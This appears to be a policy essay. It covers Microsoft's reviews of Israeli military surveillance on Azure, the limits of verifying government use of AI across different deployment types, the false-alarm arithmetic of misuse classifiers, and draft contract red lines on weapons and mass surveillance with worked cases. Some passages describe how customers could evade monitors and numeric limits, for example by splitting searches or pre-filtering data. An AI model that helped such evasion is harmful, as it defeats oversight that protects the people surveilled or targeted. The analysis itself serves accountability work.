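In May 2025 Microsoft announced that an earlier investigation, conducted internally and by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the company's terms of service or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

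Nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not read customers' content in such investigations.

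These records could confirm how much the ministry stored and where, but probably not that the files were phone calls. An Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek said the review "had determined" that the unit was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance, but Smith did not go that far. Microsoft's records partly matched a detailed press report, and it asked the ministry to explain the rest. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft has not published the ministry's answer. A supplier that cannot read a customer's files can still require the customer to account for them, and can stop the service if the answer is inadequate.

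The two reviews probably differed because the investigators in the second one knew where to look. The Guardian had named a unit, a country and a type of file, and Microsoft described the newspaper's allegations as "additional and precise". Smith credited the Guardian with having sources outside the company who had information Microsoft could not access. But the reporters also had Microsoft's own documents, so some of the evidence had been inside the company. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the unit had run out of space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". If that is right, the May review missed something that people in the company could have told the investigators.

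### After the cut-off

Microsoft disabled only specified subscriptions. It still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services such as translation, and continues its cybersecurity work. In Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025), rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend all business that contributes to abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

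The unit may have moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers before Microsoft acted. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays the Guardian's finding that the unit hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands after the August article. Sources said the data might be going to Amazon Web Services. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. If the sources are right, ending Microsoft's part in the programme did little for the Palestinians whose calls the unit had stored.

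Other suppliers may be less free to act than Microsoft. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of a Guardian investigation, Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, bars both companies from suspending access even if Israel breaks their terms of use. Google disputes this. In Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts* (2025), its spokesperson says that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the deal. Under the clause the Guardian described, Google or Amazon could have to keep providing the service even after finding clear evidence of mass surveillance.

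In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a Microsoft investigation team had travelled to Israel and that Alon Haimovich, who ran the Israeli office, was leaving. The team was examining other military units' use of Microsoft's services, and whether local managers had been open with headquarters about it. Globes relied partly on unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to respond to its report. The ministry's contract is due for renewal at the end of 2026, reportedly on a smaller scale, because defence units have moved much of their work to Amazon and Google.

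On 7 May EFF and four other groups asked Microsoft to release its findings. The June summary left the September findings unchanged, gave no further detail about the data and did not mention Haimovich. In it, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts and described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. Microsoft is also reviewing how it oversees security clearances in some foreign markets. This review could matter as much as the reporting channel, because an employee with a foreign clearance may know what a project is for but be legally unable to tell headquarters.

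### What can be checked in four kinds of deployment

Microsoft's lawyers had records to examine because the files were in Microsoft's data centres. Under other arrangements, a supplier has much less to examine. Suppose a contract forbids scoring whole populations, and an agency uses a language model to give each of a city's million adults a threat score. The table shows what each method could contribute.

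| Method | Cloud service with logs | Service that keeps no data | Classified network | Customer's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Volume, time, place and account | Volume, time and account, but no text | The customer may hold them all | None reach the supplier |
| Automated classifiers | Can check requests live and again later | Can check each request once | Can run, but the supplier may not see the alerts | The customer can remove them |
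| Summaries of use | Totals by topic, which auditors can compare with the logs | Totals that nobody can recheck | Totals that the customer agrees to release | Totals that the customer produces |
| Cleared inspectors | Can read the logs if the contract allows | Can test the classifier but not read past requests | Can read the logs on site | Can examine machines and any logs on site |
| Whistleblowers | Staff of both parties | Staff of both parties, with fewer documents | Cleared staff, through official channels | Mostly the customer's staff |

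On an ordinary cloud service, billing records show the scale of the work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's computing use to the US government or accredited auditors twice a year. They would multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilisation, the seconds it was active and the number of chips. For example, 100 chips with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The total would be the same whether the chips were scoring residents or forecasting the weather. The request logs would reveal the scoring, because they would contain a million different names and the same instruction each time. But a supplier that promises not to read content cannot check those logs, and banks and hospitals have good reasons to want that promise. A customer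 could also divide the work between several clouds, so the proposal calls for providers to share information.

A service that keeps no data deletes each request after answering it. Its classifier has to judge the request as it passes through, and if the service stores only the verdict, nobody can check it later. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) addresses a similar problem in detecting psychological risks in chatbot conversations, where privacy may prevent reviewers from reading flagged chats. It recommends testing a classifier beforehand on synthetic conversations and outside datasets, and analysing only the AI's responses. Responses alone would be enough to catch the scoring programme, since each would contain a threat score. But synthetic tests cover only the misuse their designers imagined, and real military requests may look quite different.

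Summaries of use can protect privacy by reporting only totals. A second model sorts requests by topic and leaves out small groups, so that nobody can trace a total to one user. A million requests to assess someone's threat level would stand out. But a summary that omits every topic with fewer than 1,000 requests would miss ten requests that each search an entire city's records.

On a classified network, the supplier may be unable to see anything about how the customer uses its model, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports of Claude at the Pentagon. OpenAI, however, says its own classifiers let it "independently verify" that its red lines are not crossed. Public disclosure adds little information. US agencies listed over 2,000 uses of AI in a 2024 inventory, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). The inventory covers only non-classified uses, and independent audits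 have found substantial underreporting even of those.

Cleared inspectors could read the logs without removing them from the network. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how an AI system could limit what inspectors learn by screening an organisation's code and documents and passing on only findings relevant to compliance. If it screened request logs instead, an inspector might learn that one project had scored a million residents, but not their names. According to the paper, inspectors would need to confirm that the screening happens every time and that nobody can manipulate the AI. The paper also cites nuclear power plants, where American regulators have had resident inspectors since 1978.

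When a customer copies a model to its own hardware, the supplier can see only what the customer chooses to share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers inspection visits feasible today, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out several levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The highest would include short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that this level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

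*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a technical method for an operator to prove that no undeclared work ran on a cluster of AI chips. The method does not show that the declared work was permitted, so an agency could declare the scoring programme as "regional risk assessment" and pass. It would also be little help in checking a model inside a drone.

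*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. This should appeal to armed forces. An agency could in principle prove that no account had submitted more than 1,000 names in a month. But before it could prove "no mass surveillance", someone would have to turn that phrase into a similarly specific condition, and the proof would cover only the logs the agency supplied.

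### Ten million requests and a hundred breaches

A million nearly identical requests are easy to notice, but a few breaches hidden in ordinary traffic are much harder to find, even with a good classifier. Suppose a military service handles 10 million requests a month and 100 of them are breaches, each a search through a whole population's records. Suppose also that the classifier catches 90% of breaches and a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert.

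| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Breaches caught | Share of alerts that are breaches | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999,990 | 90 | 0.009% | 83,340 hours |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% | 16 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 lawful requests, yet more than 99 in 100 alerts are false. Reading the alerts would take five or six people working full-time. The bottom row is optimistic, because a classifier that raises fewer false alarms will usually also miss more breaches.

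*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in practice but common in tests designed to study it. The paper therefore measures how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate, capped at 10%. This is a fair way to compare monitors on the paper's transcripts of AI agents at work, but a service that applied the same cap to every request in this example would generate a million alerts a month.

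A second classifier could reduce reviewers' workload. Suppose it examined the 10,090 alerts in the middle row and kept 90% of the real breaches and 1% of the false alerts. Reviewers would then receive 81 breaches and 100 false alerts, which they could read in about 15 hours, but nine more breaches would be missed. As with two human reviewers, the gain depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes.

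Reviewers could also group alerts by account. Across 2,000 accounts, 10,000 false alerts would average five per account. If one account made all 100 forbidden searches, it would have about 95 alerts, and a reviewer could start there. But false alerts are not spread evenly. A team lawfully following foreign suspects would also collect many, and the reviewer might need to know who the suspects are to tell that team's account from the one making forbidden searches.

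### Secrecy and operational security

The customer may not want anyone at the supplier to know that. According to Fox News' *Pentagon audit*, the Pentagon wants its lawful uses of AI to go ahead "without company oversight or approval". The question it held against Anthropic was reportedly about the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, though Anthropic denied discussing specific operations.

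Even records without any text can be sensitive. A sudden rise in requests from one command at night could warn an observer that a raid is coming. A collection of flagged requests would reveal more, and foreign spies would want it. Companies also leak, as the Guardian's access to Microsoft's documents showed. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 of a different risk, that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over stored data if someone suspected Israel of using it to violate human rights. That is a weaker reason for secrecy, because secrecy would hide evidence of a breach as well as evidence of a lawful operation.

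Some of these risks are manageable. The customer could keep the logs on its own network and send the supplier a hash of them each day, which would expose later changes but not entries left out before the hash was made. Reports could be delayed by 90 days, by which time most raids would be over. But a customer could use the delay to move its data. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's article, and by then thousands of terabytes had reportedly been moved.

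The Pentagon's objection to company oversight would not apply to a government inspector with the necessary clearance. The inspector could report a breach to Congress without telling the supplier about the operation, but the supplier would then have to trust the inspector's findings. An inspector inside the Pentagon would understand its systems best, but would work for the department under investigation.

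## Two red lines written out and tested

A supplier could write its red lines more precisely than Anthropic or OpenAI have done in public. The two illustrative drafts below show how a contract between an AI company and a US government department might do this. The parties would negotiate every number in them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the precise specification of useful AI rules "a critical open challenge", and some of the difficulties appear as soon as the drafts are applied to real cases.

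Anyone writing a red line has to make five choices:

- whether it depends on what a system can do or on what its user intends
- whether it forbids an act or an outcome
- whether its threshold is a fixed number or a matter of judgement
- whether it refers to existing law or defines its own terms
- whether its list of exceptions is closed or open

Published proposals disagree about how far to rely on existing law. A proposed amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would deny the Pentagon money for AI used in domestic surveillance that "would require a warrant under the Fourth Amendment". It is unsettled whether purchased location data requires a warrant, so two checkers could disagree about whether the ban applies to it. Wittes considered limiting a model to communications surveillance that Congress has authorised by statute, which would allow surveillance under Section 702 but not under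 Executive Order 12333. He rejected the idea partly because it would cover only communications.

*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, advises against relying on statutes at all. A customer does not breach a "lawful purpose" clause by doing something only arguably illegal, and the courts have settled few questions of national security law. Both drafts therefore define their own terms.

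The proposals also differ in their exceptions. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills. The one by Coons and Reed would exempt some weapons that the defense secretary considers "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives, if a person supervises them and Congress does not object. By July, the Senate's defense bill had adopted Slotkin's three prohibitions but dropped her waiver. The drafts below also have no waiver.

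### The weapons draft

In both drafts, "the Model" is the supplier's AI system and "the Customer" is the government department.

> W1. The Customer will not attack a target that the Model proposed, chose or directed a weapon at unless a named officer has approved that target.
>
> W2. A target is one identified person or object. A type of target, or everything within an area, is not a target.
>
> W3. Before approving a target, the officer must open the evidence on it. The evidence must include an observation made no more than an hour before the attack, or seven days if the target is a building.
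>
> W4. If the Model loses an approved target, the Customer will not let the Model attack another in its place.
>
> W5. The Customer will not use the Model to write software intended to attack targets that no officer has approved.
>
> W6. W1 to W5 do not apply to intercepting uncrewed missiles, shells or aircraft in flight while an operator can stop the firing. There are no other exceptions.
>
> W7. The Customer will log each approval, attack and interception, with the evidence the officer opened, and keep the logs for five years.

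| Clause | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | Forbids an act | An unapproved attack is a breach even if the target was lawful |
| W2 | Defines its own terms | Avoids the phrase "specific group of targets", which the UN chair had to explain separately |
| W3 | Fixed numbers | Checkers need not decide what "appropriate" judgment means |
| W4 | Forbids an act | An accidental switch to another target is also a breach |
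| W5 | Purpose | Ordinary navigation and camera software stays outside the ban |
| W6 | Closed exception | An official cannot add a case by declaring it urgent |
| W7 | Forbids an omission | A missing log is a breach in itself |

W4 adapts a provision of the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June. The bill would require that uncrewed weapons be unable to select and attack new targets on their own after losing contact with their operators. A supplier doesn't design the whole weapon, so W4 regulates what the Customer lets the Model do.

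The exception in W6 is narrower than those in Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let supervised weapons defend bases and ships against "materiel targets", a term that includes military aircraft but "does not include an individual". Two checkers could disagree about whether that covers an aircraft with a pilot inside, a case W6 settles with the word "uncrewed".

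### Six weapons cases

| Case | Verdict | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Model chooses which missiles to intercept in a saturation attack | Allowed if every target is uncrewed | Radar tracks, firing log and a test of the stop control | Crewed aircraft among the missiles |
| A munition uses the Model to hunt for radars in a set area for two hours | Forbidden | Mission file | None about the wording, but the ban may be too strict |
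| A drone loses its link and finishes an attack on a truck its operator chose | Allowed if it attacks the same truck | Times of the approval and the lost link, and tracking images | The images may burn with the drone |
| The Model ranks people for strikes | Allowed if an officer approves each person under W3 | Approval log and the evidence opened | Whether the officer thought about the evidence |
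| An AI agent assigns drones to targets | Allowed for approved targets while the observations are recent enough | Approvals, the agent's orders and their times | Whether anyone considered the choice of weapon |
| The Model writes a weapon's control software | Forbidden if the software is meant to attack unapproved targets | Design documents and requests to the Model | Code with several uses |

If 60 missiles arrived within three minutes, an officer would have three seconds to approve each interception. W6 therefore drops the approval and requires only that someone can stop the firing. If a crewed bomber flies among the missiles, the system has to leave it to an officer, but radar alone may not reveal whether an aircraft has a crew. W6 also does not address falling debris. Schiff's bill would require an advance review of such systems if they fire over densely populated areas. That would be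 a sensible addition, although a crew defending a city cannot choose where the missiles come from.

The officer who launches the radar-hunting munition has chosen only a type of target, an area and a time, so two checkers should agree that W2 forbids it. The Pentagon's directive would let senior officials approve the same weapon. Allowing it is reasonable to consider, since few civilians operate military radars. Under Gillibrand's bill, Congress could do so without an open-ended waiver by authorising one named weapon and its missions for three years. An amendment to the contract could likewise name one munition. But if the munition matches radar signals with its own software and the Model has no part in the attack, W1 doesn't apply, because a supplier can restrict only its own product.

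Before anyone uses the drone, engineers could drive two similar trucks behind a building 50 times and see which one the drone follows when they come out. If it never switches trucks, the engineers can be 95% confident that it would switch in fewer than 6% of such encounters. The test gives a checker some evidence when the images from an attack are lost, but it does not show what happened in that attack.

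The case of ranking people depends on the word "proposed" in W1. Just Security found that the Senate bills' prohibitions don't cover most software that helps develop targets. In June 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to ensure that humans keep "final decision-making authority" over lethal force, but an officer who approves a list without reading it would still have that authority. Under W3, the officer must at least open recent evidence on each person, and planting false targets could show whether officers read that evidence. For a building like the school in Minab, W3 would require an observation from the past week, but only if the Model had helped to propose or attack it.

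Suppose an officer approves 40 vehicles as targets from images taken at 9 a.m., and an AI agent has 25 drones to send against them. W1 lets the agent choose which 25 to hit because the officer approved all 40, but at 10 a.m. the images become too old and the agent must stop. The draft has a gap because the officer approved the vehicles but not the weapons, so the agent could send a drone with a 20-kilogram warhead where 2 kilograms would do. IHL would still require precautions, but the contract would not require anyone to check the agent's choice of weapon.

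W5 is the weakest clause. A design document for a drone that attacks any tank it finds is easy to judge. But a programmer may ask the Model only for code that recognises vehicles in video, and the same code could be used to count traffic. A developer could split the whole project into 50 requests like this. Checkers would often agree on a verdict if they had the design document, but often not if they had only the requests. The clause does allow research, because an experiment on a test range is not an attack.

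### The surveillance draft

> M1. The Customer will not use the Model to identify, locate, track, profile or score individual protected people by reading records about more than 1,000 of them in one search.
>
> M2. Protected people are everyone in the United States, and US citizens and permanent residents anywhere.
>
> M3. The count includes every protected person whose records the Model reads, even if the results do not name them and however the Customer obtained the records.
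>
> M4. M1 does not apply if (a) a judge has approved the search in an order naming the people sought; (b) the search concerns foreigners abroad and the results leave out protected people; or (c) the Model compares faces at a guarded entrance with a list of named people, and the Customer deletes all other faces within 24 hours. There are no other exceptions.
>
> M5. Whatever the number, the Customer will not use the Model to list or score protected people by religion, political opinion or presence at a protest.
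>
> M6. The Customer will log each instruction, the number of people counted, the people named and any exception used.

M1 forbids an act and sets a fixed number for "mass". The word "individual" excludes totals, so the Model could still study vaccination patterns, an example Wittes raised in objecting to a ban on analysis. M2 defines whom it protects. It covers an American in Paris. It also covers undocumented immigrants and temporary visitors in the United States, whom OpenAI's wording leaves out, according to *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*.

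M3 applies however the records were obtained, whether bought, stolen or lawfully intercepted. M4 is a closed list of exceptions. Gillibrand's bill also allows analysis with a person's informed consent, but the draft omits this because someone who needs a visa can hardly refuse consent. The bill's exception for protecting bases requires a "specific, credible, and articulable threat", which routine cameras at the Pentagon's entrance might not meet. M4(c) allows such cameras on stated conditions.

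M5 forbids an outcome (a list or a set of scores), whatever the Customer's purpose. It refers to "a protest" rather than "a lawful protest" because a government can ban a march, as Hungary did, and then say its participants have no protection. M6 requires keeping a log and does not depend on anyone's judgement about which searches matter.

### Five surveillance cases

| Case | Verdict | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
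|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the contacts on one suspect's seized phone | Allowed, with a judge's order if the phone holds records on more than 1,000 protected people | Log and any order | Whether the order covers everyone in the phone's group chats |
| Scoring the owners of a million phones from purchased location data | Forbidden | Log of how many phones the Model read | Searches split into small batches |
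| Screening 50,000 visa holders' posts for hostile opinions | Forbidden | Instructions and sample results | Scores for "risk" that really measure opinion |
| Reading foreigners' messages that include citizens' replies | Allowed if the results leave out protected people | Log and results | Descriptions that identify someone without a name |
| Naming everyone in photographs of a protest | Forbidden | Instructions, photographs and results | Lists of people suspected of a crime at the protest |

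The seized phone should be an easy case, but Gillibrand's bill handles it badly. It would forbid the Pentagon from using AI for "link analysis" of the contacts of a US person in the United States. The bill mentions activity authorised by federal law only in the last of its six prohibited purposes, which covers selecting people for investigation. Read literally, it would stop military investigators with a warrant from using AI to map a bribery suspect's contacts, unless consent or a security exception applied. The draft avoids this by letting a judge approve the search.

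For the location data, a checker would count each phone in the United States as one protected person, since the file has no names. Schiff's bill is stricter, because it would generally require an individual judicial order or similar legal authority to track even one person. But it has a drafting error, because it bans analysing brokers' data for purposes listed in "paragraphs (1) through (4)", although the purposes it seems to mean are labelled with letters. A court would probably read the clause as its drafters intended, but a hostile lawyer could dispute that reading.

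A visa officer could avoid M5 by asking for a "security risk" score instead of an opinion score. A checker could test for this by giving the Model pairs of invented accounts that differ only in their political posts. If the scores differ consistently, the Model is scoring opinion. The agency could also avoid M2 by screening applicants before they reach the United States, since M2 protects people abroad only if they are citizens or permanent residents.

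In the foreign intelligence case, suppose the Model reads messages from 5,000 foreigners abroad, including replies from 8,000 Americans, and reports that three of the foreigners are planning a bombing. M4(b) allows this. If an analyst then asks which Americans wrote to the three most often, the Customer needs a judge's order. The draft has no emergency exception, so waiting two days for an order could delay the search for an accomplice. Leaving out names may protect people less than it seems to. "A dentist in Detroit with a cousin in Istanbul" may describe only one person, and Lermen and colleagues found that AI agents can identify people from such clues for a few dollars.

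Photographs of a protest might show 800 people, fewer than the limit in M1. But if the Model matches their faces against five million driving licence photographs, it reads records on five million people. M5 forbids the resulting list at any size. Police looking for one named arsonist could get a judge's order and search for that person alone. If they want to name 30 people who threw stones, one checker may call the result a list of suspects, and another may call it a list of people at a protest.

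### Repairing the limit on searches

The limit of 1,000 people per search is easy to evade. An agency that wants to score the owners of a million phones can run 1,000 searches of 1,000 phones each. No search exceeds the limit, and if each takes ten seconds, all of them together take less than three hours.

The limit should count each person once across all searches, because adding up the files read in every search can stop legitimate work. Suppose military investigators suspect bribery at a shipyard. They have 12 suspects with 800 different contacts, and they search the same records on all 812 people 40 times over three months as new evidence arrives. The Model reads 40 × 812 = 32,480 personal files, but they belong to only 812 people.

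| Limit | A million phones in 1,000 searches | Shipyard investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people per search | Allowed | Allowed |
| 1,000 files read in 90 days | Blocked at the second search | Blocked at the second search |
| 1,000 different people in 90 days, for each investigation | Blocked, unless the agency opens 1,000 investigations | Allowed |
| 1,000 different people in 90 days, for the whole Customer | Blocked at the second search | Allowed only if all other work adds no more than 188 people |

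Combining a limit for each investigation with a higher one for the whole Customer works better than either alone. The repaired clause would be:

> M1. In any 90-day period, the Customer will not use the Model to identify, locate, track, profile or score individual protected people by reading records about more than 1,000 of them for one investigation, or more than 50,000 in total. Each person counts once towards each limit, however many searches read their records.

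The total leaves room for 61 investigations as large as the one at the shipyard. If the shipyard investigators find another suspect with 100 new contacts, their count rises from 812 to 913. A second such suspect would take it to 1,014, so they would need a judge's order to search that person's records in full. If the order takes four days, the repair delays the full search by that long.

Requiring orders to name a person would hinder police more when they have no named suspect. After three bombings, for example, they may want to know which phones were near more than one of the sites, but they have no name to put in an order. With 600 different phones at each site, the search could cover up to 1,800 people. The parties could instead let a judge approve searches by place and time, with a maximum area and period to limit the risk of a judge approving a search of a whole city.

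An agency could still get through the million phones, but at 50,000 every 90 days it would need 20 periods, or nearly five years, and much of the location data would be out of date by then.

Another drawback of counting each person once is that someone has to work out that a phone number, an email address and a face belong to the same person. Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for this kind of matching. The contract could count identifiers instead of people. If each of the 812 people at the shipyard had one phone number and one email address, the count would be 1,624, so the limit for an investigation would have to rise to about 2,000. The Customer would also have to keep a list of everyone counted, which is itself sensitive, and delete each entry after 90 days.

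### Disputes, exceptions and consequences

Someone has to settle disputes about what the text means. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* proposes that suppliers review novel uses and have a chance to withdraw their products from bad ones. The Pentagon would probably call this a veto. A panel of three lawyers with security clearances might be easier to accept. Each party would choose one lawyer, and those two would choose the third. Either party could submit a planned use and get an answer within ten working days. During an operation, the commander would follow their own reading of the text without having to consult the supplier, and would record that reading for the panel to review within 72 hours.

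The panel should publish its rulings, with operational details removed, so that later checkers can follow them. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. If several suppliers adopted the same text, one panel could serve them all, and commanders would not have to learn a different set of limits for each model. The contract would have to create the panel explicitly.

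The Customer should log every use of an exception within 48 hours, recording the clause used and the officer responsible. Gillibrand's bill sets the same deadline for telling Congress about some urgent deployments, while Slotkin's bill allows five days for reporting a waiver. The supplier would receive only monthly totals. If searches under M4(a) rose from 14 in one month to 400 in the next, the supplier could ask the panel to look at the orders.

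Worked examples would also help. Lawfare criticises a proposed federal contract clause that exempts "incidental" uses of language models without a definition, factors or examples. The parties could attach the eleven cases above, with their verdicts, to the contract. Before signing, while the wording is still easy to change, they could apply the two-checker test by having a lawyer for each side separately classify 40 more cases. They could then rewrite any clause that the lawyers applied differently.

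The text should expire after three years unless both parties renew it, and its numbers should be reviewed every year. Neither party could change it alone, and a new law or Pentagon policy would not loosen it.

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Late or missing log entry | The Customer corrects it within ten days |
| A single mistaken attack or search | The Customer reports the cause and suspends the account until it has fixed the problem |
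| Repeated or deliberate breaches | The supplier suspends that kind of use throughout the department |
| Concealment or false logs | The supplier may end the contract after a six-month handover |

With these steps, a supplier could act on a small breach without withdrawing the whole service, as Microsoft did in Israel.

### Compliance on paper

Precise wording makes it easier to comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. An officer could satisfy W3 by opening each file for one second. An agency could use ordinary database software to narrow a million phones to the 1,000 most suspicious, then ask the Model to profile only those. M1 would allow this because the Model would read records on only 1,000 people, even though the agency had examined a million.

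*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar concern about red lines for AI research. One participant said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both descriptions fit M1, which cannot detect a clever evasion but produces a count that nobody can dispute.

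A general standard can cover some of what the precise rules miss. Schiff's bill combines a list of specific prohibitions with a broad ban on uses of AI that pose an "unacceptable level of risk" to a person's safety or civil liberties. Gillibrand's bill forbids the use of AI on purchased or leaked data "for the primary purpose of circumventing" legal protections, but an agency can usually name another main purpose. A clause based on the result would be harder to avoid:

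> G1. Even if it complies with the other clauses, the Customer will not organise its use of the Model, alone or with other software, so that it attacks people without real human review or monitors the public without a judge's approval.

The panel would have to judge what "real" and "the public" mean. Complying with G1 would not excuse a breach of the other clauses, so a commander could not defend an unapproved attack by saying that it respected the spirit of the contract. The first time the panel found a breach of G1, it would order the Customer to change the practice, and penalties would follow only if the Customer continued. In the case of the filtered phones, the panel could order the agency to count everyone whose records either program had read. At the next yearly review, the parties could write that ruling into M3.

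The Pentagon could fairly object that G1 brings back some of the uncertainty it disliked in Anthropic's limits. But a commander who misread the clause in good faith would receive an order to change the practice and would not lose the Model during an operation.
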